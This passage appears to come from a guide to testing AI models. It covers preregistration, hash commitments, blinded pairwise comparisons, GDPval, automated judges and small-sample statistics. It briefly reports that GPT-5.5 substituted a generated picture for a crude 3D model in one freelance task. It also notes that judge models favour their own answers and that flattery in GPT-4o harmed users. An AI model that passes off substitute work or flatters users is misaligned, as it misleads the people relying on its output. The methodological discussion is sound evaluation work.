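Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies' claims, objected to the bet from the start. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he criticized the one-in-ten rule, the choice of the best of several models and, above all, the small number of prompts. For him, the main question was whether models had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts, and five pictures couldn't show that.

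After the 2025 result, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won but made much the same objection. The prompts had also been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters on it, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and offered Alexander a bet on it.

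In *Open Thread 242* (2022), Alexander conceded that Imagen's pictures were only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough, and that Marcus had made sensible points about how sure to be after five examples. His wider argument relied on a longer record. In *My Bet*, he took nine prompts that Marcus had used to show the failings of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and gave them to a newer model. The newer model got five to seven right, depending on how strictly he scored it. He also paired each prompt with a similar new one, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the originals. By 2025 he was arguing that "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns, though he admitted that GPT-4o still failed on his own prompt for a more crowded picture.

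Marcus is right that five well-known prompts can't establish a general ability, but his counterexamples are a selected sample too. He went looking for failures and found half a dozen in under an hour, without counting the prompts that worked. This supports his claim that failures were easy to find, but it doesn't show how common they were. Training on the published prompts can't fully explain GPT-4o's success, because it also succeeded on a new prompt he wrote about a scientist in a nightclub balancing a basketball on a frisbee.

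A better test would define the population of pictures first. For example, testers could list 20 kinds of people, 20 places, 20 animals and 20 objects, and combine them in a fixed sentence such as "a [person] in a [place] handing a [object] to a [animal]". That gives 160,000 possible prompts, from which they could draw 100 at random after a model's release. The result would apply only to scenes of that form, so a claim about five-legged dogs would need another list.

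The computer scientist Ernest Davis tracked progress by reusing a fixed set of 17 prompts, such as a rabbit with four ears and a bicycle with no wheels. In *Don't Ride This Bike!*, Marcus and Davis (2024) sent ChatGPT the original wording, explained any mistake, and gave it two more tries. In November 2024 they found only a slight improvement over 2022, with ChatGPT failing on 11 of the 17. Eight months later it failed on four, as Davis (2025) reports in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. The comparison is persuasive partly because Davis had no obvious wish to make the model look good.

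The procedure still has weaknesses. The prompts were public, and Davis improvised the follow-up messages and scored the pictures himself. The procedure also didn't cover whether a reply without a picture used up a try. When Davis asked for a coffee cup with many holes, ChatGPT answered one of his corrections with an explanation and no picture, and he let it draw again.

In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus tested a later image engine with a new, harder request, for an unusually tall tandem bicycle with luggage, and found several mechanical errors. A new prompt avoids the problem of models being trained on old ones, but Marcus had no earlier result to compare it with. Testers can get both benefits by running an old set of prompts to measure change and a fresh random sample to check that the change extends beyond the old set.

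### Proving the date of a private plan

Keeping prompts private makes developers less likely to train on them, but readers must then trust the tester about when the plan was written. A cryptographic hash solves this problem. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string.

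The tester puts the whole plan in one file, computes the file's hash and posts the hash somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow edits. After the test, the tester releases the file so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one posted earlier. If the prompts need to stay private for longer, an outside auditor can do this check instead.

Zhang (2026) used this method in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a test of whether models could work out the laws of invented worlds. Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in a file, recorded its hash, and marked that version in git, a system that tracks changes to files. Software then blocked any silent edit. Zhang's rule for fixing a real flaw was to make a new version with its own hash, keep the original and flag the change in the results.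 Git takes its dates from the user's own computer, so a tester who needs to convince strangers should also post the hash on an independent site.

If the plan is short enough for someone to guess, the tester should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. A hash also can't show that the tester made only one plan, since a dishonest tester could post 20 hashes and later reveal only the file whose plan turned out well. And hashing doesn't hide the prompts from the company whose model receives them, which is another reason to hold some in reserve.

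### When other choices change the answer

Fixing the prompts isn't enough if the tester can still change everything around them. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. To find out whether language models do the same, Vaccaro varied six things:

- nine models from three families
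- three system prompts, one of which gave the model a human-like persona
- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer
- three ways of mentioning the anchor
- five estimation questions
- two rules for handling outliers

This made 2,430 combinations, and a researcher could defend any of them. On the scale Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Some combinations gave results above 1, some gave about zero, and others gave negative results, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, truthfully report that all three showed human-like anchoring, and leave out the many combinations that didn't.

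Vaccaro presents this as an illustration, not a study of anchoring. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between models and between questions, so the combinations don't all answer the same question. But a reader who sees only one combination can't know the others exist.

Vaccaro's proposed template covers most of the charity's table and adds a history of the pilot, which records how many wordings and models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Registering the fifteenth wording after rejecting fourteen isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about the earlier attempts. The researchers also confirm that they haven't started collecting data. If they plan to check several wordings or models, they list them all beforehand and report every result. If a language model will score the answers, they fix its version and instructions too.

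Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need registration more, because researchers can so easily keep going until they get the result they want. Vaccaro was responding to some economists who see little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The argument seems right, but the low cost also lets testers register ten prompt wordings and report all ten instead of defending one.

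### Testing on the next model

Even an honest tester may register a wording that happened to work in the pilot. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest running the test on a model that doesn't exist yet, so that researchers can't have tuned their procedure to it. Researchers develop the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it once on the first eligible model released. The aim is to prevent p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result.

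Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as human or AI-written. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers used 11 configurations, some of them slanted, such as a prompt that treated polished wording as a possible sign of AI. They counted a result as a "hack" if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

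The researchers tested 20 models from four companies, 14 released before they registered their plan on 25 March 2026 and six released after. Of the hacks, 17 of 23 (74%) on the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries failed to carry over to the next model. The registered test used Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the model just before it, six failed on Grok 4.20.

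The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. A model that guessed would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31% of runs. Roughly 69% of such lucky results would disappear on any retest, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found. They report that mitigation stayed high under most other thresholds, but their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a new model from the benefit of new data. The charity may get much of the same protection by testing the current model on new prompts.

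Waiting for a newer model isn't enough unless researchers also commit to a configuration in advance. Four of the six models released after registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false effect, which someone free to search through configurations could have found. The wait was short, with a median of about ten days. The method also didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a retest of the same model did.

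This method suits claims about models in general, such as "putting the deadline first stops models from dropping it". The charity can't use it to decide whether to adopt the version it has now. But the rule for choosing a model is useful in any test that runs over months, and would have improved the image bet. Thomas and colleagues want the rule to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, with named model families, minimum standards and a plan for entirely new families. In their own test, they excluded a model if more than half its outputs were unusable.

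Researchers could register many plans and report only the successful one. Public registries offer some protection against this. AsPredicted blocks near-identical submissions, and OSF makes plans public after a set period.

### Leaving room for discovery

The most serious objection to fixing prompts and scoring rules in advance is that it removes what made hands-on testing useful. A tester who has to follow a plan can't follow up on an odd answer, and many important failures are ones nobody planned to look for. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore as much as they like, as long as they label the results as exploratory and then test any surprise separately.

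In the charity's pilot, the raters may disagree about whether a summary can replace "Friday 4 December" with "this week". They settle the point, add it to the pass rule, and freeze the plan. Then they run the test on 120 new prompts and leave the 30 pilot answers out of the final result.

While scoring those, a caseworker notices that several shortened letters contain an apology for a delay that isn't in the original. An apology could matter in a legal dispute, but the plan has no category for it. The team reports the apologies as an exploratory finding, with examples and a count. It can then write a rule for unwanted apologies and try it on the 30 reserve prompts. Thirty prompts may be too few to measure how often the problem occurs, but they can show whether it appears outside the letters where the caseworker first saw it.

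Plans also go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a rater falling ill or the provider withdrawing the model halfway through. The team should record what it changed, when, and whether anyone had already seen results. Where possible, it should report the outcome under both the old and new plans. It can also write some changes into the plan in advance. Vaccaro gives the example of researchers who agree to switch to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in the pilot.

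Testers can still converse with the model after they save the answer to be scored. They can ask why it left out the deadline, reword the request or paste in a different letter. These follow-ups go into the session log as exploration and can't change the score.

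## Blinded side-by-side comparisons

Two shortened letters can both pass the charity's rule, with every deadline and amount in place, and still affect a worried tenant differently. A blinded side-by-side comparison can pick up such differences because raters read both letters and say which is better and why, without knowing which model wrote each one. Hands-on testers often compare models side by side too, but they can usually see the models' names.

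### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the charity is choosing between its current model and a rival for writing letters. It draws 30 new letter requests from its logs, fixes its plan in advance as before, and follows these steps:

1. A coordinator who won't rate anything sends each request to both models, with the same earlier messages, attachments and system prompt, and saves the first answer from each.
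2. The coordinator removes the models' names and pastes both letters into the same template.
3. A coin toss for each pair decides which letter goes on the left. Only the coordinator has the key.
4. Two raters read every pair without conferring and choose left, right or tie.
5. They write a sentence explaining each verdict before going on to the next pair.
6. Once the verdicts are final, the raters guess which model wrote which letter, and the coordinator opens the key.

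The coin toss is needed because raters may favour whichever answer they read first. Another solution is to show each pair in both orders, which is easy when the judge is a model. Itzhak and colleagues had judge models make every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers kept the one the judge was more confident about. A stricter rule would count the pair as a tie. A person would remember the letters the second time, so it is better to give the two raters opposite orders.

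Without a tie option, raters who see no difference have to pick at random, which adds noise. But ties can make a result look better or worse depending on how the team counts them. If the rival wins 12 of the 30 comparisons, loses 8 and ties 10, it wins 40% of the time and wins or ties 73% of the time. The current model wins or ties 60% of the time, so each supplier could claim that its model wins or ties most comparisons. The team should publish all three counts and ask raters who choose a tie whether both letters are fine or neither is usable.

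### Style that gives the model away

Removing a model's name doesn't always hide its identity. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI models' work with work by other professionals. The researchers removed the models' names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers acknowledge that some graders may have worked out where the files came from.

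Converting everything to plain text, the obvious remedy, would prevent raters from judging the formatting. In GDPval that would have distorted the results, because GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly through formatting errors and Claude Opus 4.1's main strength was layout. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares.

A sensible compromise is to show raters the output as its eventual reader will see it. The charity's letters go out on its own letterhead in a single font, so the template can remove any bold type or coloured headings that a model adds. Paragraphs, length and tone should stay because they will reach the tenant. The coordinator can delete a model's references to itself under a rule fixed in advance. If the team suspects that visual style is still affecting the verdicts, a second group of raters can judge plain-text copies. If the same model wins with both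 groups, formatting alone can't explain its lead.

### Checking whether the blinding held

The guesses in the last step show how well the blinding worked. Suppose one rater names the right model for 21 of the 30 pairs. Someone guessing at random would average 15 and would be off by six or more, in either direction, about 4% of the time (two-sided binomial p = 0.043), so the result suggests that the rater could tell the models apart. With 20 correct guesses, the p-value would be about 0.10, which is weaker evidence.

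The test is two-sided because nine correct guesses would be as suspicious as 21. A rater who can tell the two styles apart but attributes them to the wrong models will guess wrong most of the time. That rater's expectations can still bias the verdicts, but in favour of the other model.

A correct guess doesn't always mean that the writing style revealed the model. A rater who rightly expects the rival to be better can often guess correctly by attributing the better letter to it. The rater should say what prompted each guess, because "It always writes 'I hope this finds you well'" suggests that the style revealed the model, whereas "it was the better letter" doesn't. The guesses come after the verdicts because a rater who has just named a model might judge the letter accordingly.

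An unremarkable score doesn't prove that the blinding worked. A rater who can identify the model 60% of the time would get 21 or more out of 30 right in only about 18% of such tests. Pooling the two raters' guesses to get 60 doesn't properly solve this, because they are guessing about the same pairs and may be using the same clue.

If the blinding fails, the team should report the failure and keep the verdicts. It can then check whether raters who had no opinion of either model reached the same result, since brand loyalty could not have biased them even if they recognized a model's style.

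### Conversations that diverge

Most people follow up on the first answer, and their next message depends on what was in it. After a turn or two, the conversations with the two models may be about different problems. Replaying a user's original follow-ups to both models doesn't work well, because a request like "Put the date back" makes no sense if the model never removed the date.

One solution is to have raters compare whole sessions, which show how often the user had to repeat an instruction. However, the transcripts are long, and the user's skill affects them as much as the model does.

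Testers can also compare finished work. Two caseworkers receive the same case, and a coin toss decides which model each of them uses, in a plain chat window that hides the models' names. Each works until the letter is ready to send, and a third person compares the letters. One caseworker may write better than the other, so each should use both models equally often over the whole test. The coordinator also needs to record how long each letter takes, because a caseworker who spends 20 minutes fixing a poor draft may end up with a letter as good as one that took two minutes.

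### Different users, different winners

Even a well-blinded comparison can mislead if the raters and the model's eventual users want different things. The clearest evidence comes from Itzhak and colleagues, who studied how people informally compare models, then automated the process.

The researchers first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Of these, 94% were AI experts or other technical people, and 92% used AI tools every day. Most (82%) said they had vibe-tested models, often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing answers side by side, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. People who volunteer for a survey about testing AI are probably keener testers than most users, so these figures are weak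 evidence about the general public.

Next, Itzhak and colleagues gathered 40 public comparisons from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Each one named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a subjective judgement. They chose the reports for variety, not to represent all such reports. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted the individual tests, and the researchers corrected the results. (They had picked those two models by vibe-testing.)

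They concluded that users personalise both what they test and how they judge it. Their tests differ in the type of task, its difficulty, how much background they supply and how strict the instructions are. Their criteria include clarity, tone, how tiring the answer is to read and whether they can use it immediately. Two people may therefore prefer different models because they sent different requests or because they wanted different things from the same answer.

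To test how much this matters, Itzhak and colleagues wrote profiles of four imaginary programmers: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 rewrote 100 short programming exercises to suit each profile without changing the tasks. Judge models then compared two models' answers from that programmer's point of view. If only one answer passed the exercise's tests, it won automatically. Otherwise the verdict depended on qualities such as clarity and workflow fit, weighted by that programmer's priorities.

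The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first model in each pair.

| Models | Request | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 v. GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| | Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 v. GPT-4o | Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| | Personalised | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro v. Gemma 3 4B | Original | 48% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
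| | Personalised | 93% | 90% | 97% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B v. Qwen3-14B | Original | 54% | 62% | 53% | 38% |
| | Personalised | 54% | 67% | 62% | 54% |

On the original exercises, GPT-5.1 lost almost every comparison judged on a beginner's behalf, even to the older GPT-4o. With personalised requests, it won most of them. Neutral rewording had little effect, leaving GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner at 6% against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. The reversals were much weaker between the two Qwen models.

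The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its solution like a tutor. This helps explain the reversal. With the original exercise, the judge was told that the answer was for a beginner, but GPT-5.1 was not. Once the request included this information, GPT-5.1 could adapt. So the experiment partly measured how well a model responds to information about the user, which is useful only if real users supply that information.

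The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks in the table, because the judges were models. They agreed with one another on 78% of comparisons on average, with a Fleiss's kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.39. The researchers checked them by having six graduate students each judge 12 comparisons from a set of 32. On the original exercises, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time (kappa 0.80) and with the judge models 89% of the time (kappa 0.78). But the researchers had chosen fairly short comparisons on which at least two judge models agreed, so the students probably had an easier job than usual.

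Only eight of the 32 comparisons used personalised requests, and agreement on those was low. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive and say that the shifts may partly reflect the judges' own preferences. This gap is serious because the reversals depend on the personalised requests. In the first two pairings, GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised requests, answered them and served as one of the judges. GPT-5.1's overlapping roles can't fully explain the shifts, because Gemini 3 Pro improved about as sharply without GPT-5.1 on the panel, and the trends were mostly similar when a Qwen model rewrote the requests. It remains unclear whether actual beginners would have reversed their preferences too.

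An average over mixed users can be useless, though. On the original exercises, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B averaged about 26% across the four profiles, far from its rate for any one of them. A team should choose raters who resemble the intended users, write down what those users care about before the test, and report each group separately. For the charity, caseworkers can judge whether a letter is accurate and saves them work, but tenants can better judge whether they understand it. The requests should also contain as much background as staff normally give, which may be nothing beyond "make it shorter".

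### Professionals as raters

GDPval is the best-known large comparison whose raters are matched to the work they judge. OpenAI built it from the work of people in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and property managers. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of its 1,320 tasks and used those for the main comparison. A typical task takes a professional most of a working day and produces a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or other file.

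In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders from the same occupation as each task saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and wrote detailed reasons without knowing which pieces were by a person and which by AI. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three graders judge each result, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, which adds up to about a year of full-time work per model.

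Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. It is reassuring that a competitor's model did best on OpenAI's own test, although the results reflect the models' tools as well as the models themselves. The researchers used Claude through its consumer interface to get its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

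The written reasons made the result far more useful because they identified what to fix, which a win rate alone would not have done. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they failed to follow instructions, and GPT-5 because of formatting. The researchers then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files as images before submitting them, which eliminated the black squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

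Two experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, counting identical verdicts as full agreement and a tie against a win or loss as half. Two people choosing at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%, so 71% is modest for experienced professionals who spent an hour on each comparison. They may have been careless at times, but in many jobs there is also more than one defensible view of good work.

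Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 wins or ties on 84.9% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67.3%. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, no longer include GDPval, perhaps because there is little room for improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested that stronger models could eventually replace human work as the standard for comparison.

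The company Artificial Analysis now does something similar. It runs the 220 public tasks and ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system that converts wins and losses into points. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points each way, so the order of these three means little. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead amounts to winning about 51% of comparisons. The scale is anchored to another AI model at 1600 points, so it no longer shows how any model compares with a professional. A panel of models has also replaced the professionals as judges.

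GDPval also leaves out much of what hands-on testers do. Its requests are detailed, and the model gets one attempt with no conversation. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Can a model replace the raters?

Using a model as the judge is faster and cheaper than using expert raters. OpenAI trained a judge for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But the judge was built on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably, for example because it had no internet access.

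The Remote Labor Index, a harder test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures how much freelance work AI can do. Its projects include jewellery design, architectural plans, animation and audio. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. GPT-5.5 scores 6.3%, against 84.9% on GDPval. Both figures come from comparisons with professional work, so the gap shows how much a win rate depends on the tasks and the standard raters apply.

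The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate the judging. The judge was an advanced AI agent that opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned its strictness on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators'. They then tried it on two newer models:

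| Models judged | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), but it accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work as people did. The researchers had tuned the judge to match people on the earlier models, so its results there did not reveal this problem.

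In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, an automated judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, but current agents are poor at operating such software. The Center for AI Safety concludes that automated judges share the weaknesses of the models they grade. It recommends using them to track relative progress but not to measure absolute ability.

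This reasoning applies less to a one-page letter, which a model can read as easily as a person can. But a judge tuned on last year's letters may overrate a newer model that makes subtler mistakes. People need to check a random sample of its judgments by hand, as with a model that codes failure logs, and repeat the check for each new model.

Using several judges can reduce favouritism. For a related test of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One judge from the panel decides each comparison, which spreads any bias across the results but doesn't correct individual verdicts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reran GDPval tasks to estimate the value of AI work per unit of energy, hid the competing models' identities and balanced their positions, but used one small Gemini model as the judge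 for its main results. In a separate check, that model and two others gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, though judges, like coders, can agree and still be wrong.

An automated judge isn't worth the trouble for the charity's 30 pairs of letters. It would be more useful for narrowing ten prompts down to two, which caseworkers could then compare for the final decision.

### What a preference leaves out

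Raters can't reward accuracy they can't check. If one letter lists the tenant's appeal deadline as 14 days and the other as 21, a rater who doesn't know the rule may choose the letter that sounds more confident. Raters need the source documents and enough time to read them. The team should also check facts separately before asking about preference, because a letter's tone hardly matters if the deadline is wrong. Itzhak and colleagues did this by running each program first.

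Losing outputs can also differ greatly in how bad they are. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A model that is slightly better on most tasks but occasionally does serious harm could easily win a side-by-side comparison. Raters should therefore mark any output that would be dangerous to use, whichever one they prefer.

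Other problems appear only after weeks of use. Flattery may be pleasant in a single reply, and the A/B test of GPT-4o showed that even ordinary users' ratings can fail to reflect the harm it does. Repetition is a lesser problem of this kind: a rater who reads "belt and suspenders" in one letter may find the phrase lively, but a caseworker who has to delete it from every letter won't. A diary study would be more likely to reveal such effects.

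## What small samples can show

Whether the charity's 30 pairs of letters are enough depends on what it wants to know. If a model writes something dangerous in one letter out of ten, the team has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 letters. But 30 letters give only a rough idea of how often it happens, and they will rarely show which of two similar models is better.

### Finding a failure once

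If a failure occurs in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance that n sessions all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.31, five sessions give an 84% chance of seeing the failure. With p = 0.05 the chance is only 23%, and the team would need 45 sessions to reach 90%.

The figure of 0.31 comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), the paper behind the popular rule that five users are enough for a usability test. Nielsen and Landauer fitted this formula to 11 studies of products such as a word processor and a telephone banking service. On average, each user or expert reviewer had a 31% chance of finding a given problem. But the figure ranged from 12% to 58% across the studies, so five people would find between 47% and 99% of the problems.

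Nielsen and Landauer also asked when further testing stops being worth the money. In a medium-sized example project, the ratio of benefits to costs was highest at four evaluations, but up to 16 were worth paying for. The rule spread through a column by Nielsen (2000), who recommended testing three or four users from each group when a product has two distinct groups of users. He also preferred three rounds of five users to a single round of 15.

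Spool and Schroeder argued in 2001 that five users were nowhere near enough to test a website. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that the 85% figure covers only problems that affect at least 31% of users on a given set of tasks, and that the calculation doesn't work for open-ended exploration. Most hands-on testing of AI models is open-ended. Even in Nielsen and Landauer's own data, 76 of the 145 problems that 15 people ran into while trying an office suite affected only one person each.

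An average also hides rare problems. Suppose half of a model's failures each affect 57% of sessions and the other half each affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five sessions would reveal only about 61% of the failures, and nearly all the missed ones would be rare. Nielsen and Landauer cite evidence that user tests find severe problems more easily than minor ones, but this may not hold for AI models, whose worst mistakes may well be among their rarest.

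Someone also has to notice the failure. If a failure occurs in 20% of sessions and the facilitator spots it half the time, the effective p is 0.10, and the chance of catching it at least once in five sessions falls from 67% to 41%. Silent failures, like Operator's freezes, therefore take more sessions to detect than obvious ones.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

Qualitative researchers often stop collecting data at saturation, when new interviews or logs no longer add categories. Husain and Shankar similarly advise reading logs until the list of categories stops changing. However, a run of logs that adds no categories is weak evidence that none are left to find. If one log in 20 still contains a new kind of failure, a reviewer has a 36% chance of reading 20 logs in a row without finding one. A codebook with five broad categories will also reach saturation sooner than one with 60 narrow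 ones, even for the same model.

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the share of future observations that will be of a type not yet seen. It equals the share of observations so far whose type has appeared exactly once. If 8 of 100 logged failures are each the only one of their type, about 8% of further failures will be of a new type. This is because, if each logged failure is treated in turn as the next one after the other 99, exactly those eight would be of a new type.

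The estimate divides by the number of failures, not the number of types. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 (46%) appear only once. But the works run to nearly 900,000 words, so the next word of a newly discovered play would have less than a 2% chance of being new. If a fifth of the charity's sessions contain a failure and 8% of failures are of a new type, about 1.6% of sessions will show a new type of failure.

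An estimate from 100 failures is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formula for a guaranteed margin of error, which is 52 percentage points for 100 observations at 95% confidence. The actual error is usually far smaller, but the true figure could easily be 3% or 15%.

Teams are also likely to recalculate the estimate as they go and stop once it looks low enough. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure, which stays valid however often testers check it. They tried it on records of real coding-agent sessions, using a model to help sort the failures into 538 categories. Getting the limit below 10% with 95% confidence took an average of 3,045 sessions. Broader categories would require fewer sessions,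 but a small team can probably only estimate what it has missed, without guaranteeing a limit on it.

### How often a failure occurs

If testers see no failures in 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, because a model that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as 3/n after n trials with no failures, or 15% here.

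When there are some failures, the textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For small samples it can give absurd results, such as a failure rate below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. If f is the observed failure rate and z is 1.96, its limits are:

(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Failures | Observed rate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
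|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | −1% to 31% | 5% to 36% |
| 24 of 160 | 15% | 9% to 21% | 10% to 21% |
| 60 of 400 | 15% | 12% to 18% | 12% to 19% |

The Wilson limit for 0 of 20 is 16% rather than 14% because the interval allows for error in both directions. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is slightly wider, at 3% to 38% for three failures in 20.

*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares these methods on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider exact intervals wider than necessary. A simple Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming at first that every failure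 rate is equally likely, then updating on the results.

The choice of method can decide a close result. In the invented results for the charity's new version, the weighted omission rate was about 9%, and the claim was that the true rate is below 15%. A textbook interval runs from 3% to 14%, which supports the claim. A Wilson interval adapted for the weighting runs from 5% to just over 15%, which narrowly fails to support it. The charity's plan should therefore have specified which kind of interval to use. The 15% figure is also uncertain, since it came from 24 omissions in 160 logs. Running the old version on the new prompts too would be better.

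### Which model is better

The simplest test for side-by-side comparisons is the sign test. It drops the ties and treats each remaining pair as a coin toss, as if the two models were equally good. The two-sided p-value is how often such models would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. It is about 0.12 for 14 wins in 20 and about 0.04 for 15. The rival's 12 wins and 8 losses in the charity's comparison give a p-value of 0.50, which is almost no evidence that the rival is better.

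A small test that finds no significant preference isn't evidence that the models are equally good. If raters truly prefer one model in 60% of decisive pairs, a test with 20 such pairs will reach significance only about 13% of the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a team needs about 2.63/d² decisive judgments for a 90% chance of detecting a preference, where d is the distance from an even split. A 70% preference (d = 0.2) takes about 66 judgments, a 60% preference about 263, and a 55% preference more than 1,000. Close contests are common. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 decisive judgments were within ten points of an even split.

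Lee suggests estimating d from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, but a pilot that small can't estimate d precisely. In Lee's example, raters prefer one model in 56% of 50 judgments, which implies that 731 judgments are needed. The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 69%, so 75 judgments might be enough, or there might be no preference to find. The charity would do better to decide how large a preference would justify the trouble of switching, and choose a sample size large enough to detect it.

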